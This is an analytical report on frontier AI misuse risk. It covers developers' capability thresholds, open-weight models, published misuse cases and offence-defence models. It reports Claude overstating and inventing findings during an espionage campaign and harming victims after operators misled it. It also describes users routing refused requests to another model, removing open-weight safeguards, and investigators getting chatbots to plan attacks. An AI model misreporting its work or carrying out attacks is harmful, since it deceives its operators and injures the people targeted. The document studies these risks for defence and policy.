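| OpenAI | High (biology and chemistry) | Making existing routes to severe harm easier | GPT-5.5 has reached it |
| OpenAI | Critical (cyber) | Opening new routes to severe harm | GPT-6 Astra was the first to reach it |
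| Amazon | Critical (weapons) | Enabling a non-expert to reliably make and use a weapon | Nova 2.0 Lite has not reached it |

Anthropic's two levels cover different attackers as well as different weapons. In its February report, the company associates known weapons with individuals or small groups who have few resources, and novel weapons with better-resourced groups, such as teams with expert support, and with damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Google DeepMind uses a threshold and an earlier warning level. According to Marshall and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro reached the warning level for weapons but not the threshold, and the company added precautions anyway.

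Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2 because it differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that kept that model below CB-2. Those weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can replace scarce human expertise.

In the company's tests of Mythos 5.2, experts used the model to work on difficult problems, one of which involved bacteriophages. Graders estimated that the experts' reports would have taken 15 working days to produce without the model, while reports produced with Opus 5.5 would have taken 8.4 days without that model. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Mythos 5.2 often overestimated how new an idea was.

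thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model should stay below CB-2, but objects that Anthropic has not made clear what result would put a model above it. If each model is only slightly better than the last, it may always seem reasonable to wait. Anthropic also changed the CB-2 threshold between its February and August reports, as the contents of the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) show, so earlier and later judgements may not mean quite the same thing.

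Outsiders check parts of this work, but the companies make the decisions. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and the firm Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. SecureBio and Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, and MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's judgement on the chemical and biological risks of Mythos 5.1. Krishna and colleagues report that the consultancy Nemesys Insights reviewed Amazon's results on weapons.

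Reviewers can find mistakes in the evidence, but they cannot stop a company from releasing the model. The company also chooses the threshold and has a commercial interest in its model staying below it. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra shows that a company will sometimes rate a model against that interest.

Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, has a broadly similar view of biology. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), she said in August that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", but that abilities were advancing very fast.

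### Where the developer's control ends

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer watch for misuse, ban a user, or require anyone to keep a classifier running. The release is also irreversible, so *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) emphasizes what a developer does beforehand.

Guerra and her colleagues at RAND tested several open-weight models and found their biology abilities quite comparable to those of the leading models. She called removing the safeguards "pretty trivial and low-cost", and said many capable actors could do it. An open-weight model's refusal rate at release therefore shows the most protection it offers, and it may offer none against a determined user. Guerra notes that closed models can be tampered with too, and that information is only one small step towards an attack. She therefore wants safeguards to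 be one of several layers of protection, including some outside the AI system, such as synthesis screening.

The gap between open models and the leading closed ones depends on the test. In August 2025, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. Reflection's results from November 2026 allow a rough comparison with GPT-6 Astra. On what appears to be the same SecureBio test about human pathogens, Beam scored 61 percent and Astra scored 65.9 percent. On World Class Bio, which has open-ended answers, the best open-weight model in Reflection's comparison scored 47.9 percent, and Astra's corrected score was 59.2 percent. Differences in test versions or in how refusals were counted could explain part of either gap with Astra.

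Open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones across many kinds of task. The Counterfactual put the average lag at roughly three months in March 2026. In cybersecurity, AISI found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, lagged by four to seven months. AISI estimates that the length of the tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, so these open models can handle tasks between about a third and a little over half as long as the best closed models can.

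Because of this lag, safeguards on closed models can keep a new ability away from most attackers only for some months, during which software companies can fix flaws and governments can prepare. After that, an attacker may be able to get a similar ability from a model with no working safeguards. The lag may be longer or shorter than average for some abilities, and a model that matches last spring's leading model on a benchmark may still be less reliable in a long attack, as Kimi K3 was on AISI's simulated network.

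Most testing does not yet account for these differences. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four ways to evaluate the particular risks of open weights. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none.

### The moving baseline

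Developers who release weights often argue that their model adds little danger because similar models are already available. This added danger is called marginal risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states that an open model adds minimal net risk if it only repeats abilities that are already cheap and accessible.

Reflection used this reasoning for Beam. It rated the model "Limited", the low-risk end of its scale, for biological, chemical and cyber risks, meaning that it does not materially change the offence-defence balance or add new threats "relative to comparable open-weight models". Beam scored 61 percent on the human pathogen test, the highest of the 13 open-weight models in Reflection's comparison and almost twice the 31 percent that SecureBio gives as a reference for experts. These results fit the rating because Beam scored only slightly higher than some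 existing models, with five of the 13 between 60 and 61 percent.

Reflection also ran a small trial in which ten novices used Beam to plan how to reconstruct a virus and ten used Kimi K3. The Beam group scored 0.4 on average and the Kimi group 6.6, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero, and one person earned about 85 percent of the Kimi group's points. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helped novices. The many zeros offer some support for this, but nobody in the trial worked without AI, so the trial could not measure how much either model helped.

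Meta reasoned similarly about its Code World Model. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that the model performed at or below the level of three open models, including gpt-oss-120b, and concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe. Reflection also compared Beam with gpt-oss-120b, as well as with newer and often stronger models. The next developer can include Beam in its own comparison.

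The argument is sound for a single decision. If a dozen equally capable models are already free to download, withholding one more would deny attackers very little and would deprive researchers and defenders of something useful. But the risk can compound when developers use the argument repeatedly. Suppose each developer may release a model that raises the risk of an attack by up to 10 percent over the models already available. After twelve releases that each raise the risk by the full 10 percent, it would be about 3.1 times as high as at the start (1.1¹²), although every developer had kept to the rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) also warns that increases which each seem acceptable can add up to a substantial total.

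A comparison of abilities can also miss other effects of a release. Reflection says that Beam needs a third to a quarter of the computing power that many models of its class use to produce answers. This benefits legitimate users, but it also makes the model cheaper for anyone to run privately. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that a comparison at the time of release cannot determine how much harm may follow, because people can modify the model later.

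The baseline can also move for closed models. Amazon's threshold requires a model to provide material help beyond what "public tools or research" already offer. If public tools include the latest open-weight models, a closed model has to do more each year to reach the threshold. Anthropic's CB-1 is less exposed to this problem because it refers to a kind of weapon, not what other companies have released. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic also separately estimates how much risk its own models add to the risk from other developers, and how much risk there would be if every developer had similar models and safeguards.

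A fixed baseline would show the accumulated change. One candidate is the 6.6 percent of novices who completed the core laboratory tasks with only the internet in the trial by Hong and colleagues. Developers could compare new models with that figure for years, however many other models had appeared. These comparisons would be expensive, and they would not show whether holding back a thirteenth similar model would do any good.

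The decision to release the first open model with a given dangerous ability matters more than later release decisions, because later developers will compare their own models with it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends the most intensive testing for open models that are more capable than the best closed ones. As long as open models remain about four months behind closed ones, few would meet that condition, even if each was far more capable than any earlier open model.

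## What have people been caught using AI systems for?

Much of the public evidence of real AI misuse comes from the companies that run the systems. They sometimes publish what they found when they investigated and banned accounts.

AI systems do not appear to have helped in any publicly known biological or chemical attack. The closest cases involve trained scientists whose research could have served either medicine or weapons. There is much stronger evidence that AI has been used in computer attacks. In some real intrusions, AI agents did most of the hands-on work and the attackers stole large amounts of data.

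Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the broadest account, covering activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases include espionage, fraud, and software for missiles and armed drones. Anthropic chose them because they were notable or new, so they are a poor guide to what misuse usually looks like. None of the biological or cyber cases involved Claude Fable or Claude Mythos, the company's most capable models.

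### Five biology cases

Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries involved. It describes the users as working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm.

| Research | Who used Claude | What Claude did | Did the classifier stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus: spread and immune evasion | Scientists linked to a military research institute | Edited research documents | It blocked a grant application, but not the later editing |
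| Bird flu: adaptation to mammals | A researcher with a credible institutional background | Helped plan studies and analyse data | It kept the work on weaker models |
| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox: immune evasion | An applicant from a state-linked laboratory | Drafted a whole grant application | No |
| Venom molecules | A researcher in a state-supported programme | Helped build a catalogue and a design program | Mostly not |
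| Toxins | A researcher in a national programme | Helped redesign toxins on a computer and write progress reports | Mostly not |

The chikungunya and bird flu projects were gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. Chikungunya is a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make the virus more harmful. Anthropic investigated because the application seemed to describe civilian research but placed the work at a military institute.

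Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models in countries where the company offers no service. The platform's developer had arranged for another company's model to answer the questions Claude refused. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The project's later documents described the changes to the virus as a loss of function. Anthropic infers from these documents that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal.

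The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The virus has killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections but does not spread efficiently from person to person. Research on how it adapts to mammals could therefore help someone predict a pandemic or cause one. The researcher could use only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that the models gave mainly clerical help.

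It is unclear how far this project had got. Anthropic says that all its evidence points to a plan in its very early phases, but it also treats the case as evidence of active laboratory programmes. Both statements could be true, because the research group probably had samples of the virus, but altering them would take much more work.

In the orthopoxvirus case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft the application, including the central hypothesis and the design of the experiments. The project aimed to identify genes the virus uses to disable immune defences and to confirm that removing one of them makes the virus milder. Someone could also use the findings to preserve or strengthen the virus's ability to disable those defences.

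The venom and toxin researchers described mostly medical aims, such as new painkillers. Anthropic's classifier let most of their work through because the company designed it to stop novices from making known weapons, and these users were specialists working on new molecules. The toxin researcher told Claude to keep the identity of some of the proteins vague in progress reports. Few other details in the five cases suggest that a user was hiding something from anyone other than Anthropic.

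### Why Anthropic could not judge their intent

Anthropic could not determine a user's intent from the requests alone, since a vaccine developer and a weapons developer may ask the same questions. It therefore relied on context, such as the institution behind a project and the user's efforts to hide. It argues that openly malicious users are usually unsophisticated and that a capable weapons programme would present its work as ordinary science. It cites the Soviet programme Biopreparat, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

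This argument is reasonable, but it leaves no easy way to clear an innocent scientist. If a plausible medical purpose may be a disguise, the five cases would look much the same whether all or none of the projects were legitimate.

Some of the contextual evidence is also weak. Anyone in a country that Anthropic does not serve has to evade its controls to use Claude, whether they study toxins or plant diseases. Sending refused questions to another model is ambiguous, because safeguards on the leading models block a good deal of legitimate virology work. The link to a military institute is more worrying, although armed forces also pay for vaccine research.

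Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for dual use.

Volz's New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes two former US officials who reviewed the report before its release. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense, called the cases chilling examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said they were real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly seeking AI's help to build dangerous pathogens.

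Both went further than Anthropic. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told Volz, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." Weber also said that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop biological weapons, which may explain his reading of the cases. Other experts cannot check that reading because Anthropic has not named the countries or laboratories.

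The cases contain little evidence of uplift, because nobody knows what the scientists would have achieved without Claude. Drafting a grant application in an hour saves time, but the applicant still has to win the money and do the experiments. Anthropic concludes that the cases do not show an imminent biological threat from Claude's help. They do show that trained researchers with laboratories want these models enough to evade the controls on them. None of the five users was a novice, so the cases provide almost no evidence about whether AI can help untrained people get close to making a weapon.

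In a case closer to that concern, police in Brazil detained a 36-year-old man in June 2026 after OpenAI alerted the FBI to his conversations with ChatGPT, according to Daily Pakistan's *Man arrested for Planning Son’s Murder using ChatGPT*. Investigators allege that he discussed killing his son and others and searched for information on poisons, including ricin. He denies intending harm, and prosecutors had not filed formal charges by the time a court released him in August.

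OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies, so they could not tell whether he had received useful help or only refusals. Police had found four bottles of unidentified substances at his home and were waiting for laboratory results. The case shows that a developer can notice and report an alleged threat, but it is not evidence that a chatbot helped anyone make a poison.

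### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes the Chinese state sponsored. (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, its label for people who misuse AI.) Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) lists technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among roughly 30 targets. The company confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

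The operators misled Claude about the purpose of the work. Claude then mapped the targets' networks, found flaws, wrote attack code, tried stolen log-in details on other machines and sorted the stolen data by value. People chose the targets and decided whether to move from reconnaissance to attack, which log-in details to use and what data to take. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

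That estimate leaves out the preparation. Klein told the news site CyberScoop that the hardest part was building the software that directed Claude, which people had to do. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* also reports at least four stages at which a person checked Claude's output or sent it back to do more. Klein thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without Claude.

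Klein's ten-person estimate is an informal judgement, but it is closer to a measure of uplift than the 80 to 90 percent figure because it compares the campaign with one run without AI. The percentage doesn't show how much AI added, since an ordinary scanning program also sends thousands of requests without anyone's help, and GTG-1002 relied mostly on freely available security tools. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, objected that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had sped up and which ones standard tools could have done just as well.

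Claude also made mistakes that slowed the operators down. It overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have log-in details that did not work. Murray (2025) suggests in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that these mistakes may explain why the group succeeded against so few of its targets. That is plausible, but a success rate of a few in 30 might also be normal for espionage against large organisations, and Anthropic gives no comparison.

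Murray's main criticism is that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other organisations could look for in their own systems. Without them, anyone who suspected they were a victim had no way to check. Klein said Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology companies and research laboratories. SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, noted that major disclosures usually also come with third-party confirmation and statements from government agencies, which can take time.

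Some specialists doubted parts of the story. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a model from an American company whose staff would probably notice them, when they could use private models. She speculated that they wanted people to see what they could do. Anthropic based its attribution partly on the targets and on similarities to earlier Chinese operations. The hackers also kept office hours and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday, but that is weaker evidence because anyone could copy that schedule.

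### Rebuilding malware after detection

Antivirus companies study new malware, work out how to recognise it and update their customers' computers to detect it. An attacker then has to write something new, which takes time and money. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 used AI agents to speed up this work. The agents checked whether security products had begun to detect the group's malware, and if so, changed and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it.

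Anthropic says its evidence is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard. The US government has tied Midnight Blizzard to Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). AI also helped the group research targets, set up deceptive emails, move through networks and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The human operators directed the intrusions and mostly stepped in to refine the instructions for the automated work.

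Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations in the group's plans and operations, most of them in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group took email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

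Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, because an attacker can now, "at least in theory", change malware faster than defenders can learn to detect it. However, Anthropic does not say how long a rebuild took or compare that with how long security companies needed to respond. The advantage also applies mainly against products that recognise known files. A product that monitors for suspicious behaviour might still detect the new version.

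This case has some outside support. The group took over hotels' guest WiFi to reach people it was interested in, and Anthropic notes that Microsoft reported on the same method in July 2026. Because two companies describe the same operation from different sides, it is more likely that the attacks happened as Anthropic says, but only Anthropic could see what the group asked Claude to do.

### Data theft for ransom

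ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. Anthropic found several separate operators that it suspects are affiliates. Most of their intrusions began with passwords or access keys that they had stolen or found exposed. One operator's software downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys their makers had left in by mistake.

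After breaking in, the operators often gave Claude a general goal, such as collecting data from a group of systems. Claude then examined the victim's systems, wrote and ran programs, and reported back. The operators chose what to pursue and made the extortion demands, often without understanding the systems they had entered. One operator went from a single stolen key to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

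The affiliates stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and published it online to press the company to pay. At an airline, they reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. Another affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. That affiliate also collected log-in tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

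Some other claims come only from the criminals. For instance, they said they could remotely control the charging of electric cars in the homes of an energy company's customers, but Anthropic does not say it confirmed this.

ShinyHunters had already carried out large thefts, so the size of these thefts does not show how much AI helped. Their speed is better evidence, because a person who has to learn each new system can attack only a limited number at once. However, Anthropic does not compare these operators with earlier affiliates who worked without AI.

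Anthropic concludes from such cases that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. One of its examples is a lone French-speaking activist who broke into political websites in the spring of 2026 and copied about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Another is a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates. The group targeted about 50 organisations and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in one month.

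These examples support the claim that AI lets small groups do more, but they are weaker evidence about beginners. Both students were taking computing courses, and one had interned at a security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another. Anthropic does not say how skilled the activist was before using Claude.

### What 832 banned accounts were doing

Individual cases can't show which kinds of misuse are common. The closest thing to a wider sample is a study by Guru and colleagues, who classified the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose these from a larger set of banned accounts because there was enough detail to identify the techniques used.

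Most of the users wanted help with preparation. AI helped the users of 560 accounts (67 percent) develop malware, but helped the users of only 54 (6.5 percent) move from one computer to another inside a network. The campaigns by GTG-1002 and GTG-20006 are therefore unusual in how much of an attack they handed to AI. Over the year, use of AI shifted somewhat from preparation and deceptive emails towards work inside networks.

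Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the damage the activity caused or could have caused. The share of accounts that scored medium or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. The score is the sum of its components, so an account can receive a substantial score without a known victim. It measures how worrying an account was, and the researchers say it does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

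They accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 attackers were active in each half of the year, 300 of them serious. If Anthropic caught 20 percent of all attackers in the first half, serious attackers would make up 30 percent of the banned accounts. If it caught 50 percent of the serious attackers and 20 percent of the rest in the second half, that share would rise to about 52 percent, even though the mix of attackers had not changed.

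The scoring method may also partly explain one of the main findings. Users who moved through networks with AI's help had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and the researchers call this activity the strongest marker of high risk. But they had given it one of the highest weights in the score, so these users were bound to score somewhat higher.

The findings on the range of techniques are more robust because they do not depend on the risk score. ITPro's *Anthropic warns AI is helping lower the bar for up-and-coming hackers* reports that the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. GTG-1002, which received the maximum risk score, used 30, but dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. Investigators who once took a wide range of techniques as a sign of a well-funded group can no longer rely on it. However,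 the count does not measure how well anyone carried out the techniques, so it does not prove that unskilled users had caught up.

### What developers do not see

A published case can show that a kind of misuse happens, but not how often. The number of banned accounts depends on how many people misuse a model, how many of them the developer notices and how many accounts each person has. The operator of the chikungunya platform returned under new identities within weeks, so that one person could be counted several times.

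Careless users are probably more likely to be caught. One ShinyHunters affiliate exposed a server's address and several passwords, and such mistakes make an operation easier to trace. Someone who asks few questions and gives each a believable purpose may never attract attention. Stolen access keys also make it harder to tell who is responsible, because the activity appears to come from the key's rightful owner. The French-speaking activist worked for a month using only other people's keys.

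Each developer also sees only the part of an operation that uses its own models. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it could observe only the use of Claude. Its 2026 report describes a China-based weapons researcher who used Claude alongside a model that ran on an internal network. No AI company has a record of such private use. If strict safeguards push cautious attackers towards open-weight models, the misuse that developers report could fall while the total stayed the same or grew.

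Commercial interests could lead companies to exaggerate or understate misuse in their reports. A company may want to look vigilant or show that its model is powerful, but it is also embarrassing to admit that criminals used its product. Anthropic proposes to address biological misuse by offering advanced abilities only to verified users, and it already runs a programme that does this. The proposal may still be right, and Weber reached a similar conclusion, but readers have to judge it on evidence that the company selected.

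Anthropic's findings can be partly checked against other sources. According to Volz, other AI laboratories have also disclosed misuse such as surveillance of dissidents by suspected Chinese and Iranian government-linked groups, so the evidence for that pattern comes from more than one company. There is less to compare for biology, since Anthropic says that to its knowledge no other company had published evidence of possible weapons-related misuse. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches includes some of the results from the 832 accounts, but Anthropic supplied the data, so this is not independent confirmation.

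Government agencies can investigate the victims' computers as well as the attackers' accounts. Murray contrasts Anthropic's 2025 report with a joint publication in which US and allied agencies gave detailed indicators of Chinese state espionage. Anthropic's 2026 report includes indicators for several of its cyber cases, which answers part of his criticism. These indicators can help a victim recognise an intrusion, but investigators can rarely tell from them whether a person or a model wrote the code.

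*US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that, in a test, federal investigators posing as ordinary users got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. This is evidence of what the chatbots would answer in late 2026, but not of how many people have asked them for such help.

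## What makes an attack cheap to mount and costly to defend against?

The harm an attack plan can cause, with or without a chatbot's help, depends partly on how hard the target is to protect. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, describe the offence-defence balance as the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them. They argue that it depends on what the attacker wants, how they attack and who the two sides are. For example, someone may be able to disrupt a company's website for an hour but not keep it offline for a month. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, similarly argue that the same AI system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another.

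### Cost, damage and the incentive to attack

Political scientists first used the idea of an offence-defence balance for wars over territory, and they usually measure it by cost. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann compare the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a state must spend $3 million to defeat a neighbour that has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1 in favour of defence.

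Garfinkel and Dafoe think a single ratio of the attacker's spending to the defender's can mislead. A state that needs $3 million to defeat a $1 million defence may need much more than $6 million to defeat a $2 million one, and many attacks succeed only in part. They therefore let the ratio change with the amount the defender spends.

Other writers also consider the damage an attack does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that a shift towards offence makes harm more likely or more severe. An attack that costs $1 million and does $10 billion of damage is more expensive than one that costs $1,000 and does $5,000 of damage, but it does 2,000 times as much damage per dollar spent.

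A third meaning is the incentive to attack. Robert Jervis's founding 1978 article on the subject included the advantage of moving first, which later writers mostly treat separately. A greater advantage for the attacker does not always make conflict worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack, and concludes that they are worst off when offence has an intermediate advantage. They then need large armies to deter each other, and any wars are large. When the advantage is high, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less costly. This result may not apply to a small group that nobody can find, because the model assumes that each side can threaten the other.

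### What "no adequate defence" can mean

People who warn that there is no adequate defence against an attack may mean four different things, and each calls for a different response.

| Meaning | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| No defence is known | A nuclear explosion over a city | Preventing or deterring the attack |
| A defence exists but is too slow | A vaccine that arrives after an outbreak has peaked | Earlier warning or faster production |
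| A defence exists but is not in place | A software fix that many owners have not installed | Automatic updates |
| A defence costs more than the defender can pay | New locks for every building that uses a master key | A cheaper defence or outside money |

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) separates whether a solution exists from how hard it is to spread. It gives the example of a researcher who in 2003 described a weakness in lock systems where a single master key opens every door. The only complete remedy the researcher knew of was to stop using master keys, but owners find them useful, and someone would have had to change the locks by hand in buildings all over the world.

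A defence can also be available to some people but not others. *The dual-use gap*, an online essay, points out that a leading AI company can hire people to respond to intrusions, while a three-person start-up cannot. An attacker willing to rob either company can choose the start-up.

Whether a defence is too slow depends on how quickly the dangerous ability spreads. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) expect dangerous abilities to appear first in the models of developers that spend the most on computing power, and to reach others as training becomes cheaper. The cost of training an image-recognition model to a given accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

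The leading developers can use the four months before open-weight models catch up to build defences, but that is too short for most projects that need factories or clinical trials. Pilz and colleagues also warn that some fields, such as biotechnology, may favour attackers so strongly that better models would not be enough to protect people.

### The attacker needs only one opening

An attacker can choose when and where to strike, while the defender has to prepare for every plausible time and place. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of the Normandy landings of 1944. The Allies spread false information about where they would land, and the German army had to divide its forces among many possible sites while the Allies concentrated theirs on five beaches.

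A short formula shows how the number of places matters. If each of n entry points has a chance q of being open, and the points are independent, then:

Chance of at least one opening = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each of 500 entry points independently has a 1 percent chance of being weak, the chance that at least one is weak is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 percent. Halving the chance at every point lowers the overall chance only to about 92 percent. To bring it down to 10 percent, the defender would have to cut the chance at each point by a factor of almost 50, or remove all but ten of the points. Removing entry points can therefore be more practical than strengthening them.

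*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an online essay, calls this the "many-to-one" problem and says it explains why offence has often won in the past. That is doubtful for land warfare, where an old rule of thumb holds that attackers need about three times the defender's strength at the point where they try to break through.

The formula can also overstate the danger, because it gives the chance that an opening exists, and an attacker still has to find it. Someone with time to try only ten of the 500 points would have about a 10 percent chance of finding one open. Automated searching can remove this limit, which is one way AI might help attackers without discovering new methods. Even an attacker who finds an opening may only reach another barrier.

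Entry points may not be independent either. If all 500 run the same software, they may all be secure or all be open. The chance that at least one is open could then be close to 1 percent, but an attacker who got in through one could get in through all of them.

### Cheap attacks and expensive responses

Some attacks work by using up the defender's time. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes how language models can produce plausible but false reports of software flaws in seconds, while experts spend hours or days reviewing them. If a report took ten seconds to write and four hours to check, checking it would take 1,440 times as long as writing it, and a thousand such reports would occupy one expert for about two years.

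The paper also cites research on attackers who hide new flaws in proposed software repairs. Attacking cost roughly a thousandth as much as defending, and automated defences detected about 62 percent of attempts. If each attempt independently had that chance of being detected, an attacker who made five would have about a 91 percent chance of getting at least one through.

A defender can still succeed when defence costs far more than attack. A bank may be able to spend a thousand times as much as a thief, and has good reason to if the money it protects is worth more than it spends. The volunteers who maintain free software usually cannot spend that much. The ratio of defence cost to attack cost also depends on what researchers count, and *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports near-parity between AI attackers and defenders that worked under the same constraints.

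### Harm that spreads by itself

An attack that spreads by itself can do a lot of harm with little effort from the attacker. Shevlane and Dafoe mention the Morris worm, a program that a graduate student meant to be harmless but that spread much more aggressively than he expected.

If each infected computer or person infects two others, one case grows to a total of 2,047 after ten rounds. If each infects only 0.8 others on average, the whole outbreak averages five cases. The defender therefore only has to block enough infections to bring the average below one. But while each case still infects two others, every round of delay roughly doubles the total, so even a defence that works perfectly can fail if it arrives late.

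A weapon that spreads can also harm the attacker's own side. That gives a state a reason not to use it, but matters less to a group that is willing to die or wants to harm everyone.

### Attackers who cannot be identified

The threat of punishment can prevent an attack that no defence would stop. Shevlane and Dafoe note that nobody can adequately protect a city from a nuclear bomb, but that a country using one risks retaliation. The threat works only if the victim can tell who attacked.

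Suppose a criminal could gain $50,000 from an intrusion that costs $1,000, and considers being caught equivalent to losing $1 million. With a 1 percent chance of being identified, the expected punishment is $10,000, so the crime is still profitable. Raising that chance to 10 percent increases the expected punishment to $100,000, which is more than the criminal could gain.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists difficulty of deterrence among the features of cyber conflict, and adds that successful defence does not discourage attackers. Both claims make sense if attackers lose little from a failed attempt and nobody traces it to them. But Garfinkel and Dafoe cite a suggestion by the political scientist Jon Lindsay that, as attacks grow in scale, changes in the costs of staying anonymous and of tracing attackers may eventually favour defenders.

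### What happens when both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe explain why the gains may not cancel out if AI made attackers and defenders equally more productive. In one of their models, an attacker and a defender independently search the same software for flaws. Each side finds flaws in proportion to its effort until none are left, and the attacker gains a zero-day by finding a flaw that the defender has missed.

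If the software has N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect to gain A × (N − D) ÷ N zero-days. The table shows the result for ten flaws when both sides make the same effort.

| Flaws each side finds | Share of flaws the defender misses | Zero-days the attacker can expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
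| 10 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides put more effort into finding flaws, the attacker benefits until each side finds half of them. After that, the defender benefits, because the attacker increasingly finds flaws the defender already knows about. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this "offensive-then-defensive" scaling, or OD-scaling.

Their model of a ground invasion produces the same pattern. A wall along a whole border is much more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, because an invader can go around the shorter one. France did not extend its Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940.

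The pattern appears if four conditions hold. Defenders must be able to stop an attack at any point they fully cover, and to cover every point if they spend enough. Spending less must leave gaps that attackers can use. Finally, an attack that fails at every point must fail as a whole.

Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets these conditions, because interceptors can miss and would get in each other's way if a ship launched enough of them to block every path. Suppose each interceptor stops its missile 90 percent of the time, and every missile that gets through hits the ship. Ten missiles against ten interceptors would produce one hit on average, and 100 against 100 would produce ten, so equal increases in spending would help only the attacker.

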